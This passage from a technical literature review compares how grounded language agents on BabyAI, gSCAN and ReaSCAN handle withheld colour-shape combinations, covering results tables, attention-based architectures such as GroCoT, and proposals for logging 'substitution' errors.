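(Percentage points, averaged over the eight levels. The last column also averages over all the changed conditions, so it doesn't isolate the yellow box or the blue ball.)

The last row makes it hard to learn anything about substitution from these scores, because the agent that never received the mission did better than the one that did. The agent without the mission apparently had only a meaningless placeholder instead of feedback at test time, so it couldn't have known which object to look for. The scores must therefore depend heavily on how the agents wander. The study was designed to test whether feedback helps, and its scores can't show how agents interpret an unfamiliar phrase if an agent can do better without instructions.

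### A version of BabyAI that can withhold objects

For *FOSSIL*, McCallum and colleagues used the second workaround, their own BabyAI-XGen. Its settings can exclude an object from the goals, the distractors or both, and can require distractors that share the target's colour or shape. In the main test, yellow balls were absent from training and appeared at test time only as goals, with similar objects around them. The agents therefore couldn't have learned to avoid yellow balls in the background, as agents might with gSCAN's red squares. However, these agents see images and had never seen a yellow ball, so they may have failed some tasks because they didn't recognise it.

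The training missions were to go to an object, pick one up, or put one next to another. The agents imitated about 12,000 demonstrations of each type. In one training set, a planner produced all the demonstrations. In the other, about two-thirds contained random actions, which the planner had to correct. Some agents also received feedback in words or small rewards for each completed sub-goal. McCallum and colleagues trained five networks for each condition and tested each network on 128 missions per test task.

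| Training | Success with yellow balls |
|---|---|
| Planner's demonstrations, no feedback | 16.9% |
| Mixed demonstrations, no feedback | 15.1% |
| Mixed demonstrations, language feedback | 68.0% |
| Mixed demonstrations, sub-goal rewards | 69.6% |
| Mixed demonstrations, both signals | 70.3% |

It is unclear how well the agents did on familiar combinations. Elsewhere, McCallum and colleagues list the same figures for the four mixed-demonstration conditions (15.1%, 68.0%, 69.6% and 70.3%) but describe them as results on familiar missions. Four matches to the first decimal place are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the labels is probably wrong. Without a reliable control, the 16.9% could reflect trouble with yellow balls or with the missions in general. The agents without feedback completed parts of many familiar missions but rarely finished them, which is some evidence of general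 trouble.

The large gain from feedback is also ambiguous. The agents received feedback during the test as well as in training, including a message when they picked up the wrong object. An agent could therefore pick up a blue ball, learn that this was wrong and try something else. Sub-goal rewards give similar hints. In a separate comparison, agents succeeded 12.7% of the time without any reward, 13.7% with a reward only at the end of the episode and 69.5% with sub-goal rewards. When the researchers removed the language feedback at test time, the success rate of agents that relied on it collapsed.

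However, the strict rule barely affected agents trained with feedback, so they seldom picked up wrong objects on familiar missions. McCallum and colleagues did not apply the rule to the yellow-ball missions, where it would have shown whether the agents found the ball directly or by trial and error.

In a related test, the training missions contained no yellow objects at all, yet agents with language feedback succeeded 66.5% of the time when the goal was yellow. These agents could not have learned from their missions what "yellow" looks like. They may have used the shape, ruled out the familiar colours, or tried several objects. Agents that succeeded with yellow balls could have done the same, so their success doesn't prove that they combined "yellow" and "ball".

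### Networks that link each word to one attribute

*Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* (Spilsbury and Ilin, 2022) tests agents on GoToLocal, a BabyAI level with a single room and distractors. The agent sees the whole room and has to signal "done" in front of the object it has chosen. Signalling at the wrong object ends the episode with no reward, so the agent cannot find the right one by trial and error. Spilsbury and Ilin withheld one object type for each colour: red ball, green box, blue key, purple ball, grey box and yellow key. The two test sets, one with familiar pairs and the other with withheld pairs, had 480 missions each.

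The paper compares its agent with a standard transformer and a FiLM network, in which the command rescales the features computed from the scene. All three learned by imitating a planner. Both standard networks did worse on the withheld pairs, although the transformer did fairly well with enough data.

Spilsbury and Ilin examined the choice of object separately from navigation by training the part of each network that locates the target and scoring its predictions. They used a soft F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network misses the target or marks other cells.

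| Network for locating the target | Familiar pairs | Withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Sparse attention | 0.974 | 0.069 |
| Factored attention | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Sparse factored attention | 0.951 | 0.951 |

FiLM's score of 0.015 is well below the 0.1 or so that a network would get by marking one of ten objects at random. The split removes missions by their goal, so red balls could still appear in the background of training missions, and the network may have learned to reject them, much as the gSCAN baseline seems to have done with red squares. Spilsbury and Ilin do not report which wrong objects the networks or the agents chose, so it is unclear whether FiLM marked a blue ball, a red box or nothing at all.

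Their own method, sparse factored attention, compares the command with each attribute of an object separately. The score of the cell in row $j$ and column $k$ is

$$S_{jk}=\prod_{q}\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{w}\hat c_{jkq}\cdot\hat g_w+\beta\Big)$$

where $\hat c_{jkq}$ is a vector for attribute $q$ of whatever is in the cell, such as its colour or type, and $\hat g_w$ is a vector for word $w$ of the command. Training sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\sigma$ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. Because the results are multiplied, an object needs to match in every attribute. A blue ball matches "red ball" in type, but its colour brings the product close to zero.

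This is the "factored" part of the method. The "sparse" part is a training penalty on every link between a word and an attribute, which encourages the network to keep only the links it needs. Without the penalty, some networks developed an unwanted link between "box" and blue. In the table, separation by attribute without the penalty gives 0.739 on withheld pairs, while the penalty without the separation gives only 0.069, which suggests that the separation matters more.

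The full agent adds a planner that finds a route to the highest-scoring cell. With 50 demonstrations per goal, it succeeded about as often as the standard networks did at their best, with about 2,500, and it did equally well on withheld pairs. Much of this depends on BabyAI supplying colour and type as separate numbers, so the network doesn't have to learn to tell them apart, and on using single-part missions, because the method can't handle missions with several parts.

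### Agents in rooms and grids with the same task

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, gave agents similar tasks in a gridworld and in simulated 3D rooms. The agents learned by reinforcement and had no special components for combining words. In the colour and shape test, the agent had to choose between two objects, and the wrong one always shared the target's colour or shape. The agents chose correctly 91% of the time in the gridworld and 97% in 3D on colour and shape combinations withheld from training.

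An agent that understood only one of the two words would score 75% if the distractor matched the target in colour half the time and in shape the other half. Most of these agents must therefore have used both words. There was only one wrong object, so when the agents made one of their few errors, they either went to an object that matched half of the description or failed to reach anything.

A second test withheld pairings of a verb and an object. The agents learned to lift ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed, and then had to put the other seven there. They succeeded 40% of the time in the gridworld and 63% of the time in the 3D room. When Hill and colleagues gave the gridworld agent a limited view centred on itself, its success rate rose to 60%. They report that agents in the gridworld failed either by putting the wrong object on the bed or by running out of time without doing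 anything decisive. Only the first kind of failure could be a fallback on a familiar command, but Hill and colleagues do not report how often each kind occurred or which wrong objects ended up on the bed.

Hill and colleagues also found that acting step by step can help an agent generalize. They trained the same network either to choose between two objects in a still image or to control an agent that could walk up to them. On combinations of colour and shape withheld from training, the still-image version was right 80% of the time and the moving agent 100%. They attribute the difference to the more varied views that a moving agent gets.

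Their clearest evidence of substitution comes from tests of the word "not". In a 3D room with two objects, agents learned commands such as "find a box" for every object, but learned negated commands, such as finding something that is "not a box", for only some. The researchers then tested "not" with the remaining nouns. Agents that had learned "not" with only six nouns chose correctly 40% of the time, which is below chance, so they usually went to the object they were supposed to avoid, as if "not" were missing.

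Suppose every error ended at the named object. The agents then did what the familiar command required in 60% of the episodes, but they may have guessed in some of those. If they guessed whenever they didn't follow the familiar command, they followed it in 20% of the episodes and guessed in the other 80%. If they never guessed, they followed it in 60%. The actual rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the substitution rate can't narrow this range because the room contains only one wrong object.

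Hill and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned "not a box" as a list of the other objects they had practised with. Such a list wouldn't cover a new noun, which may explain why the noun itself had so much influence. Accuracy on new nouns rose to 60% when agents learned "not" with 40 nouns, and to 78% with 100. So the tendency to follow the familiar command depended strongly on how varied the training was.

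### New words and combined policies

Two other BabyAI studies are sometimes relevant to this question, although neither withholds a combination in the usual sense. In *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020) trained agents on missions such as "go to the green ball before go to the green box". They added a diagnostic classifier, a linear layer that predicts the agent's current target from the network's internal state at every step. In the test, one object had a colour or type that the agent had never seen.

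When the type was new, the classifier raised success from 22% to 35% in the simplest level. In the harder levels, agents with the classifier failed less often by visiting the objects in the wrong order, but ran out of time more often. Van der Meer and colleagues watched these agents and saw that in most cases they avoided the familiar object but didn't reach the new one. This is close to the opposite of substitution, since the agents recognised that the familiar object was wrong but still couldn't find the right one. The study measures wrong-order failures and timeouts separately on familiar missions, but for new words its table gives only success rates and episode lengths.

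In *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2021) trained separate skills for picking up red things, picking up keys and so on. A language model translated "pick up the red key" into the expression "pickup red and pickup key", and the agent combined the two skills by taking the lower of their two values for each action. The agent learned 18 such missions one after another. With a pretrained language model, the second mission took 86% less training than the first, but this measures how quickly the agent learns a new mission, not what it does before practising that mission.

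Cohen and colleagues warn that the agent can settle on using colour alone or type alone unless the penalty for failure is larger than the reward for success. If the only distractor is drawn at random from the 18 kinds of object, it shares the target's colour but not its type in two cases out of 18. An agent that used only colour, and chose at random when both objects matched, would therefore succeed about 94% of the time, just short of the 95% at which Cohen and colleagues considered a mission learned.

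Their study doesn't report which wrong objects the agent picked up, but its design would make substitution unusually easy to detect because the language model writes out its chosen combination of skills. If the model translated "red key" as "pickup blue and pickup key", a researcher could see which familiar mission the agent was about to carry out.

### What a BabyAI test should record

| Study | New at test time | Evidence about the wrong object |
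|---|---|---|
| McCallum and colleagues, 2023 | Yellow box; blue ball as the fixed object | None |
| McCallum and colleagues, *FOSSIL* | Yellow ball | Strict rule, on familiar missions only |
| Spilsbury and Ilin | Six pairs of colour and type | Score for locating the target, not broken down by object |
| Hill and colleagues, "not" | "Not" with new nouns | Errors go to the named object more often than chance predicts |
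| Hill and colleagues, putting | Seven objects to put on a bed | Failures described but not counted |
| Van der Meer and colleagues | New colours and types | Remark that agents avoid the familiar object |
| Cohen and colleagues | Missions learned one after another | Warning that agents may use one attribute |

The BabyAI studies show that many agents succeed less often on withheld pairs, but they don't show that the agents carry out familiar missions instead. The best evidence of such substitution in the table concerns negation and comes from a 3D room, not a gridworld. The *FOSSIL* strict-rule result shows that agents pick up wrong objects and then recover, but only on missions whose combinations they had already seen.

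To measure substitution, a researcher would need a log of each episode. It should contain the first object the agent reached, every object it acted on, and the first training mission that its behaviour would have satisfied. The researcher could get the last of these by running BabyAI's verifier at every step for all the training missions that make sense in the room. Three invented episodes of "pick up the yellow ball" show what this would add:

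| First object reached | Objects picked up | First training mission satisfied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue ball | Blue ball, then yellow ball | Pick up the blue ball | Success |
| Yellow ball | None | None | Out of time |
| Blue ball | Blue ball | Pick up the blue ball | Out of time |

The success rate counts the second and third episodes the same way, although only the third agent pursued the wrong object. It also misses the substitution in the first episode, so a substitution rate for BabyAI should cover all episodes, including successful ones.

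Log entries for "go to" missions can mislead, because an agent can satisfy one by accident if it faces an object while passing it. Picking up an object or signalling "done" is better evidence of what the agent was trying to do. An agent is also more likely to reach nearby objects first, so the researcher should compare the log with that of an agent that simply visits the nearest objects, and with the tested agent's own log on familiar missions.

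BabyAI-XGen already has settings for a required "done" signal, the strict rule, and distractors that share an attribute with the target. McCallum and colleagues have also published their trained networks, so a researcher could run this test on yellow balls without training new ones.

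## Architectures and training data that improve the choice of object

Agents can now choose the right object almost every time on gSCAN's three colour and size splits. The LSTM baseline did poorly on all three in 2020, but a year later a transformer, a network built mainly from layers of attention, scored 99% or more on each. Several other methods appeared in between, and they are still useful to compare because each changes a different part of the system and most were tested to see whether that change was what helped.

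GECA adds artificial examples to the training set. *Think before you act* adds a prediction of where the target is. In *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding*, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) build a separate network for each command based on its grammatical structure. The graph network in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* passes information between the objects in a scene before the agent acts. The models in the last two rows of the table are transformers, one by Qiu and colleagues and the other, GroCoT, by Sikarwar and colleagues.

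| Method | Random split | Yellow squares | Red squares | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM baseline | 97.7% (0.2) | 55.0% (39.4) | 23.5% (21.8) | 35.0% (2.4) |
| Baseline with GECA | 87.6% (1.2) | 34.9% (39.3) | 78.8% (6.6) | 33.2% (3.7) |
| Target prediction, "world" version | 93.9% (0.7) | 87.3% (4.4) | 79.8% (11.0) | 52.8% (10.0) |
| Target prediction, "both" version | 94.2% (0.7) | 86.5% (6.3) | 81.1% (10.1) | 43.4% (7.0) |
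| Network assembled from a parse | 96.7% (0.6) | 94.9% (1.3) | 67.7% (10.8) | 76.8% (2.3) |
| Graph network | 98.6% (1.0) | 99.1% (0.7) | 80.3% (24.5) | 87.3% (27.4) |
| Cross-modal transformer | 99.95% (0.02) | 99.9% (0.1) | 99.3% (0.9) | 99.0% (1.2) |
| GroCoT | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

(Exact match on gSCAN, averaged over three to six runs. Brackets show standard deviations, except in the two target-prediction rows, where the source calls them standard errors. GroCoT's scores come without a measure of spread.)

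### Extra examples and an extra prediction

Good-enough compositional augmentation (GECA) swaps fragments that occur in the same contexts in the training commands, each of which is joined to a list of the target's attributes. For example, it can turn "walk to a red circle" into "walk to a red square". It then replaces the red circle in the scene with a red square and keeps the action sequence, which is still correct because the target is in the same cell.

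The red-square split withholds red squares as targets, and this procedure restores them. Ruis and colleagues report that the baseline's score rose from 8.5% to 98.0% on commands with just "the red square", and from 52.9% to 95.1% on commands with just "the square", where the baseline had seemed to avoid red squares. With "small red square" and "big red square", it reached only 78% to 79%, perhaps because the network associated the size words too closely with the objects that were originally its targets.

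GECA improved accuracy on red squares but not on yellow squares. Ruis and colleagues suggest that it produced too few commands containing "yellow" to outweigh the many that called a yellow square just "the small square" or "the big square". GECA also lowered the score on the random split by ten points. Some of its swaps are wrong, because no two verbs or adverbs in gSCAN call for the same actions. The gain on red squares is weak evidence of the network's ability to combine "red" with "square", because GECA added examples of that combination to the training data.

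*Think before you act* keeps the original examples but adds one label to each, the cell that contains the target. Ruis and colleagues had already tried this, but they predicted the cell from the decoder's attention summed over the whole action sequence, and their network scored only 11.7% on red squares. The new method predicts the cell before the first action. In the "world" version, the encoded command determines which cells to attend to, and a linear layer predicts the target's cell from the result. The "both" version also uses the scene to determine which words to attend to. The network then weights each cell's features by the cell's score in the prediction, so the decoder that generates the actions cannot easily ignore it.

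This last link turned out to be essential. Without it, the "world" version still located the red square in 65.3% of the tests, but it executed only 19.2% of the commands correctly. On the random split, the same network located every target and executed 90.0% of the commands, so ordinary slips in walking explain only a small part of the difference. One part of the network could often pick out the red square while the part that acted did something else. Training a network to identify the right object therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will go there. (Where it went instead is unknown, because the paper reports only the exact match and the accuracy of the prediction.)

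With the link in place, both versions did far better than the baseline on yellow and red squares. They improved less on relative size. When the command named a colour, the "world" version scored between 58% and 70%, not much more than the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two circles of that colour. On "the small circle" it scored 42%. Having to find a target doesn't help a network much if it has learned the wrong meaning of "small".

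### Networks assembled from words or objects

Kuo and colleagues build the structure of the command into the network. A parser works out which words modify which. Each word has its own small recurrent network, or module, and the parse determines how the modules connect. For example, the module for "square" passes its output to the one for "yellow", and so on up to the verb, whose module chooses the next action. Like a BabyAI agent, the network receives the scene at every step.

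The modules send each other nothing but attention maps, which assign a weight to each of the 36 cells. For a word $w$, the map is

$$a_w=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(h_w,\;o\odot a_1,\;\dots,\;o\odot a_n)\big)$$

where $h_w$ is the module's own memory, $o$ holds the features of the scene, and $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the maps from the words below it in the parse. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the features of each cell by the weight that the map gives it, and MLP is a small network that combines the results. In a command about a small yellow circle, the "circle" module highlights every circle, and the modules for the adjectives narrow the selection.

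Restricting the modules to exchanging maps helps with unfamiliar pairs. During training, the "yellow" module receives maps from "circle" and "cylinder" but never from "square". It can still process a map from "square" in the usual way, because every map is a set of highlighted cells. If the modules exchanged arbitrary vectors, "yellow" would have to process a vector from "square" without having been trained on any.

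Kuo and colleagues tested this by changing what the modules exchange:

| What the modules exchange | Random split | Yellow squares | Red squares | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors only | 49.8% (5.1) | 4.4% (2.9) | 5.5% (1.8) | 27.2% (3.8) |
| Vectors and maps | 96.1% (1.4) | 79.4% (32.7) | 43.9% (15.4) | 68.8% (34.7) |
| Maps only | 96.7% (0.6) | 94.9% (1.3) | 67.7% (10.8) | 76.8% (2.3) |

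The vectors-only network is a poor control because it hasn't learned the task properly. The other two networks perform almost equally on the random split, so they are easier to compare. The network that can send both vectors and maps can do everything the maps-only network can, yet it averages lower on the withheld combinations and varies more between runs. With the extra channel, the network seems to learn a way of fitting the familiar combinations that doesn't carry over to new ones.

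The scores also depend on the parser. The figures above come from using a semantic parser with a rewritten form of the grammar that generated gSCAN, so the network starts with much of the right structure. With two off-the-shelf English parsers, the scores on yellow squares were 80.8% and 58.4%, and those on relative size were 53.0% and 28.3%. All versions also used a dictionary to learn that "small" and "big" are opposites. Kuo and colleagues don't test the network without the dictionary, so how much it contributes to the relative-size score is unclear.

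These networks would suit a study of substitution. If an agent told to walk to the yellow square walked to the blue one, the maps would show whether "yellow" had highlighted the wrong cell or "square" had outweighed it. Kuo and colleagues point out that such errors are visible in the maps, but don't report an analysis of failures on the withheld commands.

The graph network starts with a representation of each object's colour, shape and size. Four rounds of message passing then update each representation with information from all the other objects, weighted according to the command. A circle's representation can then include the fact that another circle is larger, which an agent needs to know to apply "small" to a size that was never called small in training.

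Without message passing, the same network scored 44.2% on yellow squares, 36.0% on red squares and 50.3% on relative size, against 99.1%, 80.3% and 87.3% for the full version. Message passing therefore helps, but the improvement could come from comparing objects with one another or from letting the command influence how the network represents them, since removing message passing removes both.

Training also didn't always produce the better solution. A mean of 87.3% with a standard deviation of 27.4 points would fit, for example, five runs near 98% and one near 31%. As with the baseline's results on yellow squares, the average may not be close to any individual network's score.

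*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* also contains some rare evidence about the baseline's wrong choices. In one pictured failure, the target is a small red square, but the baseline attends to two small blue squares and picks one of them. The paper calls this "a common mistake" when the scene contains similar objects that were targets in training. Falling back on familiar commands would produce this kind of error, but the paper supports its claim that the mistake is common with only a few pictures and gives no count to compare with chance.

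### Attention between the command and the scene

Qiu and colleagues used a type of transformer already common in work on images and text, with no parser, no label for the target's location and no special treatment of objects. The model takes the same command and symbolic scene as the baseline. Its encoder has two streams of six layers each, one for the words and one for the grid cells. In every layer, cross-modal attention lets the word and cell representations draw on each other. A decoder generates the actions from both streams.

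Unlike in the baseline, the cell with the yellow square can therefore carry a signal that it matches both "yellow" and "square" before the decoder produces its first action.

Qiu and colleagues trained the transformer without this exchange to find out whether it caused the high scores. They ran the same test on their spatial-relation commands, such as "walk to a blue square north of a red circle". The agent uses the red circle, called the reference object, to find the target.

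| Test set | With cross-modal attention | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| gSCAN: random split | 99.95% (0.02) | 96.7% (4.3) |
| gSCAN: yellow squares | 99.9% (0.1) | 31.4% (11.4) |
| gSCAN: red squares | 99.3% (0.9) | 32.4% (7.0) |
| gSCAN: relative size | 99.0% (1.2) | 43.2% (22.8) |
| Spatial I: random split | 94.7% (0.2) | 92.7% (0.9) |
| Spatial II: red squares as target or reference | 64.4% (4.5) | 46.7% (2.2) |
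| Spatial III: green squares paired with blue circles | 94.9% (0.2) | 92.9% (0.8) |
| Spatial IV: yellow squares as target | 49.6% (3.5) | 10.8% (1.8) |
| Spatial V: target north of the reference | 59.3% (5.6) | 86.3% (1.5) |
| Spatial VI: target south-west of the reference | 49.5% (6.5) | 87.1% (2.2) |

On gSCAN, the transformer without the exchange still does well on familiar commands, but on withheld ones it does about as badly as the LSTM baseline, which also combines words and cells only in the decoder. Using a transformer is evidently not enough to do well on the withheld commands. All versions have around 3 million parameters, so network size doesn't explain the difference between them.

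Which stream the decoder can use matters much less once the encoder has combined the two. When Qiu and colleagues stopped the decoder from attending to the scene, the transformer still scored over 97% on yellow and red squares and 88% on relative size. The decoder must have got the target's location from the representations of the words, which had picked up the information from the cells.

FiLM networks also combine the command and the scene early, but they do so by rescaling features, without attention between words and cells. Qiu and colleagues' version scored 94.0% on yellow squares and 60.1% on red squares, well above the baseline, but only 31.6% on relative size. To find the small circle, a network has to compare objects, and rescaling the features for the whole scene at once doesn't make this easier.

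More exchange between command and scene is not always better. In the last two rows of the table, removing cross-modal attention raised the score by 27 points on split V and 38 points on split VI. Training for split V includes targets north-east and north-west of the reference object but none due north. Training for split VI includes targets to the south and to the west but none to the south-west.

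Qiu and colleagues suspect overfitting. They found that the transformer with cross-modal attention was slightly more accurate on the familiar relations closest to the withheld ones, such as "north east of", at about 95% against 93% to 94%, but was less able to extend what it had learned to the withheld relations. One would expect this if the network had learned each relation as a separate arrangement of cells, although no one has examined it closely enough to confirm that.

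These two splits could also be used to measure substitution. When the command gives a direction, the scene may contain a distractor that is identical to the target but stands in a different direction from the same reference object. A network that treated "north of" as "north east of" could then walk to that distractor. Only exact-match scores are available for these tests, so we don't know how many failures were of this kind.

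### GroCoT and longer commands

GroCoT (Grounded Compositional Transformer) keeps cross-modal attention and scores 99.5% on split V and 96.5% on split VI. Cross-modal attention therefore can't be the whole cause of other models' low scores on these splits, and its effect depends on the rest of the network.

Sikarwar and colleagues made three changes to the earlier transformer to build GroCoT. First, GroCoT treats each grid cell separately and gives it an explicit row and column, whereas the earlier network used convolutional filters, which are best at relations between nearby cells. Second, it adds self-attention layers between the cross-modal ones, so that words attend to other words and cells to other cells before the two streams exchange information. Third, it uses the corrected encoding of objects in the corner of a box.

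Explicit rows and columns seem the most likely reason for the improvement on splits V and VI, because "south-west of" can then be worked out by comparing rows and comparing columns. But this is a guess, since Sikarwar and colleagues tested the three changes separately only on ReaSCAN.

On ReaSCAN, whose distractors make most of the words necessary, the differences between networks are much larger than on gSCAN:

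| Split | LSTM baseline | Graph network | Cross-modal transformer | GroCoT with plain self-attention | GroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares | 50.4% | 92.3% | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Red squares | 14.7% | 42.1% | 58.9% | 88.1% | 93.1% |
| "Small cylinder" | 50.9% | 87.5% | 93.3% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| New pair of objects | 52.2% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| New pair of relations | 39.4% | 52.8% | 59.3% | 86.4% | 86.0% |
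| Third condition | 49.7% | 57.0% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| Nested clause | 25.7% | 22.1% | 25.5% | 23.4% | 27.3% |

(Exact match on ReaSCAN.)

The cross-modal transformer scores 99.3% on red squares in gSCAN but 58.9% in ReaSCAN, so the gSCAN score doesn't show that the network has a general ability to treat as a target an object that appeared only in the background during training. No network does well on nested clauses, where the training data don't determine the meaning.

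Of the three changes, the added self-attention layers helped most. On their own, they raised the average over the seven splits from 69.9% to 77.7%, and the score on red squares from 58.9% to 87.6%. The new position encoding alone raised the average by less than a point. All three together raised the average to 82.2%.

Sikarwar and colleagues also replaced the alternating layers with the plain self-attention of the original transformer, and the average fell only to 80.8%. The two-stream design therefore doesn't seem to matter much, provided that words and cells can influence each other before the decoder starts.

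The scores in both tables are harder to compare because the researchers chose their final networks differently. Sikarwar and colleagues picked the best version of each model with a validation set that contained a few examples from every withheld split. *Think before you act* used only examples like those in the random split. The networks never trained on the validation examples, but seeing how they score on a few withheld commands is an advantage in choosing between them, because two networks can score equally well on familiar commands and very differently on withheld ones. This advantage probably doesn't account for a gap as large as the one on red squares, but it could account for a few points elsewhere.

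GroCoT scored 99.9% on every ReaSCAN split when the command included the target's cell number, so almost all its errors without it come from failing to locate the target. The simple classifier that predicts the target's location from the encoder's output was also wrong on 84% to 95% of the examples GroCoT got wrong, depending on the split. On gSCAN's direction and adverb splits, supplying the cell number leaves scores at or near their old values (0% on D and G, and 23.4% on H), because those splits require new sequences of actions.

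### How one attention layer finds an unseen pair

Sikarwar and colleagues also wanted to know how attention combines a colour and a shape it has never had to combine. GroCoT is too complicated to analyse directly, so they built a smaller task, RefEx, in which the network receives a 6 by 6 grid and a phrase such as "green square" and only has to name the target's cell. The simplest version has three colours and three shapes. In training, green squares are never targets, and red circles never appear at all.

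A single layer of attention with a single head, meaning one set of attention weights, solves this version. It receives 38 inputs, two words and 36 cells. The code for a cell has a 1 for its colour and a 1 for its shape, and the code for a word has a single 1. The network gives cell $i$ the score

$$L_i=b_i+\sum_{j=1}^{38}\alpha_{ij}\,s_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{38}e^{M_{ik}}}$$

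and chooses the cell with the highest score. Here $M_{ij}$ measures how well input $j$ matches cell $i$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the resulting share of the cell's attention, and $s_j$ is the amount that attention to input $j$ adds to the score. The starting value $b_i$ is the number of attributes in the cell, which is 2 for an object and 0 for an empty cell.

Sikarwar and colleagues simplified the trained network into a version that makes no errors. In this version, $M_{ij}$ is 1 if input $j$ is a word that names one of the cell's attributes, and 0 otherwise. Attention to a word has a value of 12, and attention to a cell has a value of 0.

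Suppose the command is "green square". For the cell with the green square, both words match, and each contributes $e^1\approx 2.72$ to the sum in the denominator. The 36 cells contribute $e^0=1$ each. The two words therefore get $5.44/41.44$, or about 0.131, of the attention, and the score is $2+12\times0.131=3.57$. The same calculation for other cells gives:

| Contents of the cell | Matching words | Attention on the two words | Score |
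|---|---|---|---|
| Green square | both | 0.131 | 3.57 |
| Green circle | "green" | 0.094 | 3.12 |
| Red square | "square" | 0.094 | 3.12 |
| Red cylinder | none | 0.053 | 2.63 |
| Nothing | none | 0.053 | 0.63 |

The green square receives the most attention because it matches both "green" and "square". Each word matches it separately, just as "green" matches a green circle and "square" matches a red square, so no part of the calculation is specific to green squares.

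The values in the trained network are less tidy, but they follow the same logic. Sikarwar and colleagues print the full matrix $M$ for one network. Every match between a word and an object lies between 2.9 and 7.9, and no mismatch is above 1.7. The code for a green square is also equal to the code for a green circle plus that for a red square minus that for a red circle. Since $M$ is linear in these codes, its values for the green square follow from those of the other three objects:

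$$M(\text{green square},\text{“green”})=7.84+(-3.49)-(-0.34)=4.69$$

$$M(\text{green square},\text{“square”})=-6.10+7.15-(-4.86)=5.91$$

Both results agree exactly with the printed matrix. Training on the other three objects fixes the match values for the fourth, so the new pair needs no parameter of its own. In the LSTM baseline, the formula that matches words with cells includes a nonlinear step, and the convolutional filters mix each cell with its neighbours, so training on other objects doesn't fix the value for a yellow square.

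One layer is also enough for phrases with a size word, such as "small blue square", even though the network has to compare objects. Phrases that relate one object to another need a second layer. When a phrase described an object by a property it shared with another, such as size, one layer scored 78.8% on the random split and 32% to 34% on withheld combinations, while two layers scored about 99% on both. Presumably, one layer finds the reference object and the next finds the target. On ReaSCAN, where a command can describe three objects, similar networks' accuracy in locating the target levelled off after about three layers on most splits.

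### Objects that are only ever in the background

The one-layer network eventually succeeded, but in Sikarwar and colleagues' first experiments it handled every withheld combination perfectly except green squares. Red circles should have been harder, because the network had seen many green squares in the background but had never seen a red circle anywhere.

The researchers suspected that the network had learned from the background objects that a green square is never the target. They removed about 75% of the green squares from the training scenes and retrained the network, and its accuracy on green squares rose to 100%.

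This is a fairly direct demonstration of a learned habit of avoidance, and it qualifies the explanation above. The attention layer's structure makes the right solution easy to represent, but training can still produce a different one when the data favor it. With only a quarter of the green squares left, ignoring them presumably brought too little benefit to outweigh the simpler rule.

In the same experiment on ReaSCAN, the transformer did better on the red-square split when its training scenes had no red squares in the background, even though it had only 200,000 training examples, less than half of the full set. A comparison network was trained on scenes that kept all the red squares. The results appear only as a bar chart without exact values, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

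To stop the network from avoiding red squares, GECA makes them targets during training, while Sikarwar and colleagues remove the examples in which a red square appears but is not the target. Only the second method keeps the test intact, because the network still never has to walk to a red square during training. Both methods require the researcher to know in advance which object the network will avoid, which is easy only for someone who designed the split.

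The result also suggests a way to separate avoidance from substitution in the baseline's failures on red squares, which is to remove red squares from the training scenes and repeat the test. Failures that disappear were probably due to avoidance. If, in the remaining failures, the agent goes to blue squares or red circles more often than chance predicts, that would be better evidence of substitution.

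### How much data these networks need, and in what form

Qiu and colleagues' transformer needs a lot of training data for a language with only 675 possible commands. On most splits it needs about 40% of the gSCAN training set, which is around 147,000 demonstrations, or more than 200 per command. Without cross-modal attention it needs about 70%, and on the spatial-relation splits any reduction in training data lowers this version's scores.

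With a smaller vocabulary, the transformer needed more demonstrations of each command. Qiu and colleagues removed the words "cylinder", "blue" and "while zigzagging", which left about 110,000 training examples, and the transformer needed more than 80% of them, or around 88,000. That total is lower than before, but the smaller vocabulary allows only 288 commands, so the number of demonstrations per command rose from about 220 to about 300. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the network sees fewer combinations and so has less evidence of how words combine. Hill and colleagues found something similar in their experiments with "not", where agents did much better on new nouns after practising with more nouns.

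All the gSCAN and ReaSCAN scores in this comparison also come from networks that receive each object as separate labels for colour, shape and size. The one-layer solution works because the researchers supplied a code in which a green square is the sum of a part for "green" and a part for "square". A network that receives a photograph has to learn to separate the attributes first. If its representation of "green" differs between squares and circles, the values for an unseen pair no longer follow from those for the seen pairs. Sikarwar and colleagues name the reliance on separate labels as a limit of their work and would like to see similar tests with natural images.

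Agents can succeed on withheld pairs even when their input is images. Hill and colleagues' agents saw simulated 3D rooms and chose correctly 97% of the time on colours and shapes they had never encountered together, although they had only two objects to choose from.

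## Methods that improve the recombination of actions

Qiu and colleagues' cross-modal transformer scores at least 99% on gSCAN's colour and size tests. But it never completes a walk to a target in the south-west (split D), never carries out "cautiously" correctly after one example (split G), and gets 22% of the "pull while spinning" commands right (split H). Better matching of words to objects has hardly changed the scores on these three splits, so other researchers have tried changing how a network produces its actions.

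Four of these attempts made real progress on at least one of the three splits. Setzler and colleagues used recursive decoding, which shows the network an updated scene after each action. *A Minimal Model for Compositional Generalization on gSCAN* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) introduced a very small network that keeps a record of its recent actions. Ruis and Lake divided the task among separately trained modules. Spilsbury and colleagues gave a network demonstrations of similar commands in the current scene.

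| Method | D: South-west | G: "Cautiously" | H: "Pull while spinning" | Extra help |
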